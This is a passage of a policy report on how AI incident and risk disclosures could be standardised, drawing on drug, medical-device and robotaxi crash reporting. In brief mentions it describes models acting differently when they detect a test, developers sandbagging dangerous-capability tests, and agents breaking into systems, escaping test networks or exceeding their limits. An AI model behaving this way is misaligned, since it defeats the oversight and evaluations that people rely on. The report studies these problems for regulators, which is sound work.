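| Result with a margin of uncertainty | Small differences may be chance |

The number of attempts allowed per task can alone greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a test on any one attempt. Its expected score is 20% if the developer allows one attempt, but 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, if the developer allows ten independent attempts and counts any success. Two companies could publish these figures for equally capable models, and a reader who saw only the percentages would think one was far more dangerous.

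Uncertainty in test scores matters because many tests are small. A model that solves 10 of 50 tasks scores 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. If a rival company's model scored 28% on the same test, that would be weak evidence that it was more capable.

Results with safeguards off suggest what somebody who stole the model could do with it, while results with safeguards on suggest what a customer could do. If one company publishes only the first and another only the second, nobody can compare their results. A form should have a field for each, where a company can write "not tested" if it did not run that test.

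Other parts of the disclosures have no agreed unit. Companies have no accepted way to calculate the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so they would fill a standard field for it with guesses. It is also a matter of judgement whether a company's safeguards, or its plans for keeping control of a model, are adequate. On these topics, a law can require companies to make a written argument under common headings and to state what evidence would change their minds.

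The amount of internal use is an intermediate case. A company can count the hours its AI agents work, but an agent that runs ten times faster does more in an hour. The company could report hours, sessions and the number of actions that changed something outside the test environment. Analysts could then see whether a trend depended on which unit they used.

AI risk reporting also has no conversion factor like the one that expresses methane emissions as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Nobody knows how many points on a hacking test equal one point on a biology test, so an office shouldn't add the results into a single danger score. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) has a milder version of this problem, since a total in pounds counts a pound of a very toxic chemical the same as a pound of a mildly toxic one.

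### Whether early standards would freeze bad measures

The main objection to standardising is that AI tests go out of date quickly. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that some models have already matched or exceeded human baselines on some kinds of task. Once every model scores near 100%, a test is no longer useful for comparing them, but a law that named it would oblige companies to keep running it. Companies would also have reason to train their models for the official test, which would raise scores without making the underlying ability easier to judge. On a test of dangerous abilities, they could instead try to score badly by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

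Volkswagen gamed emissions tests by fitting diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls up to full strength. On the road, the cars emitted far more. An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, even if nobody intended this.

These are good reasons not to write particular tests into a statute, but weaker reasons against standardizing how tests are described. The number of attempts and the state of the safeguards will matter whichever test is used, so the law can make these standard fields and leave the list of tests to an office that revises it on a schedule. The TRI already has a similar yearly routine, with instructions for each year's data. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) also invites comments on whether the agency needs the information and how to reduce the burden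 of supplying it.

When the office revises a test, companies need to run both the old and new versions for a year so that analysts can compare scores from before and after the change. Suppose models average 60% on a hacking test in 2027 and 90% in 2028, when the office introduces a harder one. If models average 30% on the new test in 2028, an average of 45% in 2029 shows further improvement. Without the 2028 score on the new test, an analyst would see 60%, then 90%, then 45%, and might conclude that the models had become less capable.

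Conversion factors need the same care, because a new factor changes a plant's total even if its emissions stay the same. The GHGRP's factor for methane recently rose from 25 to 28. A plant that emits 900 metric tons of methane a year and no other greenhouse gas would have gone from 22,500 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to 25,200, which is above the reporting threshold. New York's own greenhouse gas rule measures warming over 20 years instead of the federal 100, which makes methane count about three times as much. Analysts can convert between the two only if they have the tonnage of each gas, not just the total. An AI law should likewise require companies to report the number of tasks attempted and solved, not only a score.

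An office could make the tests harder to game by keeping part of each one secret and replacing it every year, although the office would need skilled staff or a contractor to write new tasks. It could also ask for each developer's best result under any conditions, which would give companies less room to choose a flattering setup. New York's office could adopt a common template by rule. California's could publish the same template as a voluntary form, and the legislature could make it compulsory after companies had used it for a year or two.

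## Estimating what goes unreported: the record of drug safety reporting

A common template can improve the reports companies file, but it can't show how many incidents they leave out. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because most side effects never reach their databases. Researchers have measured this underreporting, and analysts have developed ways to find dangers in the reports that do arrive.

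### How drug reporting works

Companies that sell medicines must tell regulators about suspected side effects. In most countries, doctors and patients may report them but don't have to, although France requires health professionals to do so. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report any suspected side effect, even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it.

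An international guideline for companies, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), sets a low bar for a valid report. It needs only four elements:

- a suspected reaction, or another reportable observation such as an overdose
- a suspected medicine
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

If a doctor or patient volunteers a report, the event counts as a suspected reaction even if they don't link it to the medicine. The company must try to find any missing element of the report, and it must submit the most urgent reports within 15 calendar days.

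An AI report equivalent to the minimum valid drug report would identify an event, a suspected model, an affected person or system, and a reporter. SB 53's four required items don't include the model, so an analyst in California could know less about which product was involved than an analyst reading a minimum valid drug report.

Regulators can pool drug reports because companies send them in a shared electronic format. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it also codes reactions with a standard medical dictionary, so "renal failure" means the same thing in every report.

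On 11 March 2026, the FDA began replacing seven databases with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it planned to extend to every product it regulates by the end of May. According to the agency, the old databases processed about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch did not change what companies must submit.

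### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions among a group of patients and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not.

| Reactions studied | Median share unreported |
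|---|---|
| All 37 studies | 94% |
| General practice, all reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| General practice, more serious reactions (same 5 studies) | 80% |
| Hospitals, more serious reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs (19 studies) | 85% |

An AI office can't use the 94% figure to correct its own counts. Even for drugs, the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. A hundred reports would mean about 560 reactions if 82% went unreported, and 5,000 if 98% did.

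Later studies also found large gaps. Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, estimated that staff at one French university hospital had reported 12.9% of kidney injuries caused by drugs. A second French study of such injuries, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, found 6.1% of them in the national reporting database. French law already required health professionals to report drug reactions, especially serious or unexpected ones, so a legal duty that nobody enforces may do little to increase reporting.

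Reporting rates can also vary widely between similar reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

These figures mostly reflect the habits of doctors, who are busy and often unsure whether a drug caused the reaction. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review by the same team, which found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to underreporting. AI developers employ engineers and lawyers who know the reporting rules, but the developers have more to lose from a report than a doctor does. Medical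 device manufacturers are a closer comparison.

### Late reports from device manufacturers

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their medical devices to the FDA, generally within 30 days of learning about them. More than 95% of the reports in the FDA's device database come from manufacturers, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked how promptly manufacturers filed about 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022.

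| Time from the manufacturer learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. The demonstrably late share is 13.6%, including reports of 1,004 deaths.

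Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices. Analysts looking for new dangers would therefore have received some of the most important reports late.

The researchers relied on the manufacturers' own dates, so they could not detect a company that misstated when it learned of an event. They also could not count events that manufacturers never reported. According to MedTech Dive, they recommended warning letters and further enforcement, because weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA tolerates late reports. An AI office could easily avoid the unusable dates by having its form reject blank or impossible ones.

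Reports that arrive on time can still be too incomplete to use. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) examined reports about certain diabetes drugs. Of the 269,763 such reports in the FDA's database, only half included the date of the event, and only 30% had every field the study checked. Serious reports were more complete: 61% included a date, compared with 42% of the rest.

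Software failures may be especially hard to see in such systems. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 were under the product codes for software that is itself a medical device. There were far fewer of these products than of pumps or implants, and the count leaves out software built into other devices. But a wrong calculation may also go unnoticed because it looks like an ordinary medical decision, while a patient can usually tell that a pump has stopped. A wrong answer from an AI model can go unnoticed in the same way.

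### Why reports follow novelty and publicity

Doctors tend to report more reactions to a drug when it is new, a pattern known as the Weber effect. They are also more likely to report severe or unfamiliar reactions. News coverage and changes in the law can raise the number of reports too. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers almost two decades of German reports, concludes that nobody can tell how much each of these influences contributed.

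In French hospital data, Rolland and colleagues found that diuretics, which make patients pass more urine, were involved in about 41% of drug-induced kidney injuries. Doctors know this risk well and seldom report it. Antibiotics were involved in only 18% of the injuries but were the most common group in the reporting database, at 37%. A regulator that ranked drugs by the number of reports would have prioritized antibiotics over diuretics, even though diuretics were involved in more than twice as many of the injuries.

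AI developers may behave similarly. They are likely to watch a new model closely in its first months, and they may stop reporting a familiar failure while it is still common. Publicity about one company's incident can also prompt others to search their records. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

### Finding a signal without knowing how many people took the drug

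The FDA usually doesn't know how many people took a drug, so it can't turn reports into a rate of side effects. Analysts can still compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about others. The proportional reporting ratio is:

share of the drug's reports that name the effect ÷ share of other drugs' reports that name it

| | Reports naming the effect | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
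| The drug | 20 | 200 | 0.10 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 5,000 | 0.02 |

The ratio is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2 to 7.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The effect's share of reports is five times as large for this drug as for the others, which warrants investigation. The ratio does not mean that patients who take the drug are five times as likely to suffer the effect.

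The great advantage of the ratio is that underreporting does not change it if all reactions to a drug are underreported equally. If doctors had reported half as many reactions of every kind to this drug, 10 of 100 reports would name the effect, and the share would still be 0.10. But uneven reporting, where some reactions are more likely to be reported than others, does distort the ratio. Before any publicity, the drug might have had 184 reports, 4 of which named the effect, for a ratio of about 1.1. If a television report about the effect then prompted 16 more patients to report it, the figures would become 20 of 200 and the ratio would rise to 5, although the drug would be no more dangerous than before.

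A surge in reports of one side effect can also hide a real signal for another. If a separate scare led to 800 new reports of nausea from the same drug, the original effect would make up 20 of 1,000 reports and its ratio would fall to 1. Analysts who suspect this can leave out the nausea reports and recalculate.

Even a ratio free of these distortions would not establish the cause, because people who take a drug differ from people who don't, starting with the illness they take it for. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes spontaneous reports as useful for detecting signals but insufficient for showing causation. It also illustrates how hard single cases are to judge with a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had been taking a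 placebo.

An AI office could use the same ratio to check whether unauthorised form submissions, for example, make up an unusually large share of reports about one developer's agents. The office would not need usage data, but it would need coded fields and many reports. If 2 of 5 reports about one developer's agents involved such a submission, compared with 3 of 25 about other developers' agents, the ratio would be 3.3, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 15. With so few reports, reading all 30 would be more informative than calculating a ratio.

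### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

A ratio can point to a danger but can't show how many cases went unreported. Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals, can estimate that number from two incomplete lists of cases.

Suppose developers report 40 incidents to a state office in a year. An independent list, compiled from the complaints of affected organisations, contains 30. Staff match the two and find 12 incidents on both. The developers therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents on the independent list, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40% of the total:

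estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 42 are on neither. A version of the formula that works better for small numbers adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives a total of about 97 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses this version to measure how many infections a disease surveillance system catches.

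Rolland and colleagues used this method to get their figure of 12.9%. Hospital records contained 460 kidney injuries caused by drugs, staff had reported 67, and 59 were on both lists. The small-number formula gives an estimated total of 521, which leaves 53 cases on neither list.

The calculation depends on several conditions:

- both lists use the same definition of a case
- they cover the same period and place
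- staff identify every match correctly
- each case has the same chance as any other of getting onto a given list
- being on one list does not affect a case's chance of being on the other

Publicity violates the last two assumptions. A well-known incident is likely to appear on both lists, because the developer can't hide it and outsiders have heard of it. This inflates the overlap, so the lists look more complete than they are and the estimated total is too low. The table splits the same 40 reports, 30 independent cases and 12 matches by whether the incident received publicity.

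| | Publicised | Not publicised | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by developers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| On the independent list | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| On both | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 120 | 100 |

Treating the groups separately raises the estimate from 100 incidents to 140, which lowers the estimated completeness of the developers' reports from 40% to 29%. An office should therefore record which incidents were already public when the developer reported them. Errors in matching usually make the estimate too high. If staff missed two of the 12 matches because the lists used different dates, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120. A shared incident number would prevent most such errors.

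The French reporting data also violated one of the conditions, because the cases that staff had reported were more severe than the rest. This probably had little effect on the estimate, since the hospital records contained about 88% of the estimated total and few cases had to be inferred. No list of AI incidents is nearly as complete.

The hardest part of applying capture-recapture to AI incidents is finding an independent list. SB 53 lets members of the public report to the same state office as developers, so public reports could supply one. But outsiders can learn of some incidents only from the developer. Philadelphia's police did not know about the false murder tip until Anthropic told them, and a list of public complaints would never include an agent's failed attempt to escape from a test network. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many incidents of a given kind occur if one of the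 lists could never contain them.

A developer could use the method to estimate how many of its own incidents go unnoticed. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that many companies already collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. Matching these against the incidents found by automated monitors would give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, also warns that such records could help people sue the company, so they may need the same legal protection as a developer's analysis of causes.

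### Looking for cases instead of waiting for reports

Drug regulators have increasingly added active surveillance, in which they search health records for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build such a system, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same query, such as how many patients had a stroke within 30 days of starting a drug, and they return totals without handing over patients' files.

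The records show how many people took the drug, so analysts can calculate a rate, and they include patients on other drugs for comparison. No doctor has to suspect the drug or fill in a form. According to BMJ Group, an editorial published with the study of late device reports called for the same approach to devices and described the existing database as a useful adjunct. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that reactions should be easier to document in patients' electronic records, since clinicians care most about the patient in front of them.

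Health records still need careful searching. In the French hospital study, only 80 of the 460 drug-related kidney injuries carried a code for an adverse drug reaction. A search for that code would have missed more than 80% of these injuries. The researchers instead searched for any kidney injury, and experts reviewed 3,641 hospital stays, about one in eight of which were relevant.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a health record is the log of what a model did. Developers already run automated checks over stored logs, and Sidhu and colleagues note that these can find failures that real-time monitors miss. Each quarter, an office could ask every large developer the same question, such as how many agent sessions included an attempt to reach a blocked network, and request the total number of sessions. The developers would keep the transcripts and return only counts. CSET has recommended exploring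 automated collection of incident data, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

Random samples would let the office estimate how much a developer leaves out. Suppose a developer runs 50 million agent sessions in a quarter, and reviewers examine 100,000 chosen at random. They find four in which an agent broke through a limit, which implies about 2,000 in all. If the developer reported 200, it reported about 10% of the total. With only four cases in the sample, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 550 to 5,100, and the share reported anywhere from 4% to 37%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges.

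Sampling works badly for rare events. A failure that occurs once in ten million sessions would happen about five times in the quarter, but a sample of 100,000 would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. To find such failures, the developer has to search all its logs with an automated filter, as Anthropic did with 481 million transcripts, and the filter may miss those its designers did not anticipate.

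The insurers that search Sentinel's records did not make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. An AI developer would have more reason to hide what it found, because it would be searching for its own failures. Cloud providers and large business customers also hold some logs and could run the same queries on them. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that signs of an incident may be scattered among such companies and that no single company can see everything.

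### What news-based AI databases capture

Most public data on AI incidents come from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public and ranks its most active contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. Both can reveal new kinds of harm that no law covers, and they don't depend on a company's willingness to report. They are much worse at capturing minor events, failures inside companies, and harms that victims don't realise were caused by an AI system.

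Abraham and colleagues tested how well such data track a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, so the researchers compared those reports with the autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received reports of up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match.

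The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from public health, which run from no evidence of a harm, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare and under control. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa of 0.06 indicates almost no agreement beyond chance. The news-based database contained no incident in 54% of the months, although the state recorded at least one collision in every month.

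The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the database's series seems to include incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so it would not have matched the state's list even with perfect news coverage. But the result is still a strong reason not to judge trends in AI safety by the number of news stories.

The researchers propose that experts interpret the data instead of relying on a formula. They read the database's individual reports and identified Waymo's early testing in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. In a fairer test, experts would classify a less familiar technology and check their answers against data they had not seen.

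Interest in such judgements is already high. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) had become a default business model. According to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* reported this four days later as the finding of a "study". An office that publishes its own judgements should expect that the press may report them the same way, and should state next to each one how many incidents it is based on and how staff found them.

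### Few developers and rare events

Drug databases receive reports from so many people that one doctor's habits barely affect a trend. If only five to eight large developers report to an AI office, one of them could change the national total by installing a better monitor. The statistical methods also need far more cases than SB 53's trigger is likely to supply. Suppose developers report four incidents, an independent list contains three, and one is on both. The small-number formula gives an estimate of nine. If staff decide that the match was really two separate incidents, the estimate rises to 19. If they find a second match, it falls to about six.

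Combining several years of reports would provide more data, but AI models and monitoring change so quickly that the share of incidents reported in 2027 may not apply in 2029. These methods are better suited to contained incidents and near misses, which are more common. An estimate from those can't simply be applied to grave incidents, because companies may report minor failures more readily than serious ones, or less readily, since a death is harder to hide.

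With so few reporters, an AI office could also ask every large developer within a week how it decides what to report, which the FDA cannot do with every American doctor. The office could ask what each company's monitors look for, what share of sessions they cover, who reviews the alerts, and how many alerts the staff dismissed last quarter. It would learn, for example, that one developer checks all its agent sessions and another checks 5%. That could explain a large difference in reports better than any formula applied to a dozen cases, although the answers would not produce a precise correction factor.

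## Publishing data that outsiders can analyse: the record of automated vehicle crash reports

An AI office that asks developers how they decide what to report has to judge the answers on its own. If it also publishes incident data, researchers, insurers and journalists can look for errors and patterns that its staff miss. The closest existing example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes most of what they send.

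### The Standing General Order

The reporting duty comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which named 106 companies as of May 2026. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, can do all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls steering and speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash only if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

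| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, except tow-aways |
| 15th of the next month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of likely property damage, and cheaper ones if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | None |

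NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) starts the reporting deadline on the day a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. The fine for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report that arrived a year late could therefore bring a fine of about $10 million, ten times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

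NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that a report takes about two hours to complete and that the agency will receive about 9,600 reports and updates a year. The agency posts them online every month in files that anyone can download. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the files include the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a narrative of the crash.

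The latest amendment, which took effect in June 2025, removed the requirement to report some minor collisions, mostly those in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. It also generally stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. An analyst who compared raw counts from before and after that month could mistake the effect of these changes for an improvement in safety. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it, but the agency plans to replace it with a permanent regulation.

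### Faults in the public files

One crash can produce several rows of data, because companies file updates and more than one company may report it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) began with 3,773 filings about automated driving systems. After Jang removed old versions, parking-lot crashes and cases in which the system was not verifiably in use, 3,031 reports remained, describing 2,668 separate crashes. Jang found only five pairs of duplicates that NHTSA's shared incident number had not already linked, which is good evidence for giving AI incidents a shared identifier.

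Companies also fill in the same field differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, whereas Cruise, a former rival, entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021 to 2024 reports for "None" yields 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including crashes reported with a remote operator brings the total to 576 and cuts Waymo's share to 79%.

Tow-aways are misleading for another reason. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Robotaxi companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is weak evidence of a serious crash. An AI incident form could create the same problem if shutting down a model counted as a sign of severity. A cautious developer that took its model offline after every incident would then appear to have the worst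 incidents.

NHTSA lets companies claim that three fields are confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. The order tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on them. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports and withholds the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none, which makes it hard to believe that crash narratives are inherently trade secrets. Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

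Published narratives have limits too, since the companies write them. Jang used an AI model to read the narratives and compared its answers with the coded fields. The narrative did not mention police involvement in at least 46% of crashes for which a coded field named a police agency. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion from the narrative in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed events. An AI office should therefore publish coded facts alongside any narrative.

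The least visible fault is that manufacturers detect some crashes more reliably than others. Some cars send crash data to their manufacturer within moments, while others send none, so the manufacturer learns of a crash only if somebody tells it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system and found that Ford's data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators called. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are "likely not comprehensive".

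If a company has to report an event only once it hears of it, it has a reason not to monitor for such events. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company able to monitor its vehicles to find reportable crashes. Similarly, an AI law could set a minimum level of monitoring for agents that can reach the open internet. Until one does, AI incident counts should be read cautiously. Tesla's 85% share of crash reports, for example, could reflect more driving or better crash detection as well as more dangerous software.

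### What analysts could do without mileage

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Analysts can still compare the mix of crashes without those figures, as drug regulators compare the mix of side effects. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions.

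Jang also found that, among the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the car in front about one-eighth as often as another car hit them from behind, a ratio of 0.12. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each rear-end crash between two of them has one vehicle in each role. The low ratio suggests that automated vehicles rarely run into others, although abrupt braking could also lower it by causing more cars to hit them.

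Neither comparison shows whether automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers do. If every type of crash became twice as common, the mix of types would stay the same.

### What Waymo's mileage made possible

Waymo chose to publish its mileage, which allowed researchers to calculate crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) combined that mileage with crashes reported under the General Order. The vehicles had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In an early version of the study, they had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers.

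That rate represents only about three crashes, when human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. One more crash would have cut the reduction to about 80%, the figure Jang gives for the published version. The team's next study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, enough to examine 11 types of crash separately. It found 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

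Waymo employees wrote both studies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a company often has the best data for judging its own product and also an interest in the result. They call for open methods and independent replication, but do not consider such studies invalid.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released an independent analysis in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how researchers read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that 22% were serious enough that a human driver would have reported them to the police. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human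 drivers in the same places. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash narratives.

The human baseline is open to several objections:

- **Reporting thresholds differ.** Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that human drivers often never mention to the police. IIHS adjusted for this by judgement. If the researchers had counted a third more of Waymo's driverless crashes as serious enough, its rate would still have been about 57% lower than the human one.
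- **Many robotaxis are empty.** In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passengers, so fewer people were there to get hurt. This accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injured somebody.
- **Places and roads differ.** Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result comes from about 555,000 miles, over which a human driver would have had only about two police-reported crashes at the average rate for the four cities. The study excluded freeways.

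These objections affect the size of the difference more than its direction, at least for the streets Waymo drove on. None of this is evidence about other companies. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily, so a law meant to produce comparable rates must require it.

Mileage must also cover the same period and places as the crashes. The insurance paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate the mileage for its crash data using totals Waymo had published for other dates. The plausible range was 100 to 130 million miles, which gave a crash rate between 4.8 and 6.3 per million miles.

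NHTSA has so far declined to collect mileage. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it can request mileage during an investigation. However, Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* quotes the agency as saying that the permanent rule may require fleet numbers and miles travelled.

### California's disengagement reports

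Mileage data can't make up for an unreliable count of events. Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California have had to report their miles and their "disengagements", meaning occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a test driver took over. Dividing one by the other gives a rate that looks like a measure of safety.

Lin and colleagues explain that the state did not design the reports to compare companies. Companies reported disengagements differently and tested different vehicles on different routes. The reports also left out tests on private roads and in other states. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, even if its software was better. If investors or journalists ranked companies by disengagement rate, a company could improve its ranking by testing on empty roads or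 discouraging its drivers from intervening.

Counting how often staff stopped an AI agent would have the same weakness, because the count would partly measure how cautious the staff were. The number of times an agent tried to reach blocked networks depends less on anyone's judgement, though it still depends on monitoring.

### Exposure figures an AI law could require

No single figure serves AI as well as miles serve cars.

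| Exposure figure | Incidents it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Agents exceeding their limits | Time spent waiting may count as work |
| Sessions | Failures that occur once per task | Companies may divide the same task differently |
| Actions on outside systems, such as logins and form submissions | Break-ins and unauthorised submissions | Companies must agree on what counts as one action |
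| Active users | Harm to people who use chatbots | One person may use a model far more than another |

The law should require separate figures for internal and customer use. Suppose a developer's agents cause 6 incidents in 2 million hours of internal work and 6 in 60 million hours of work for customers. The next year, internal work doubles to 4 million hours and causes 12 incidents, while the hours and incidents for customer work stay the same. The combined rate rises by 45%, from 0.19 to 0.28 incidents per million hours, although neither kind of use has become more dangerous. Separate figures for agents with and without internet access would prevent a similar error.

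Developers will probably object that these numbers are commercially sensitive. Customers' agent-hours would show rivals how fast a product is growing, and internal agent-hours would show how much of a company's research its models do. Both are real reasons to limit publication, but not to withhold the figures from the office. Collecting them should cost little, because developers already measure much of this use to bill customers and manage their computers.

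Publishing incident counts and rates without the hours would not keep the hours secret. If an office reported 12 incidents at a rate of 0.4 per million hours, anyone could divide 12 by 0.4 to get 30 million hours. The office could instead publish an index of each developer's hours. If a developer's index rises from 100 to 250 while its incidents rise from 4 to 7, readers can tell that the rate fell by 30% without learning the actual hours. Rounded hours would also allow comparisons between companies, which an index does not. With ten incidents, chance alone makes the underlying average uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, so rounding the hours to the nearest 10% would lose very little precision.

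Exposure figures are least useful for estimating the risk of catastrophes. Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in rare, severe outcomes. No plausible number of agent-hours would let an analyst estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What outsiders can see under the AI laws

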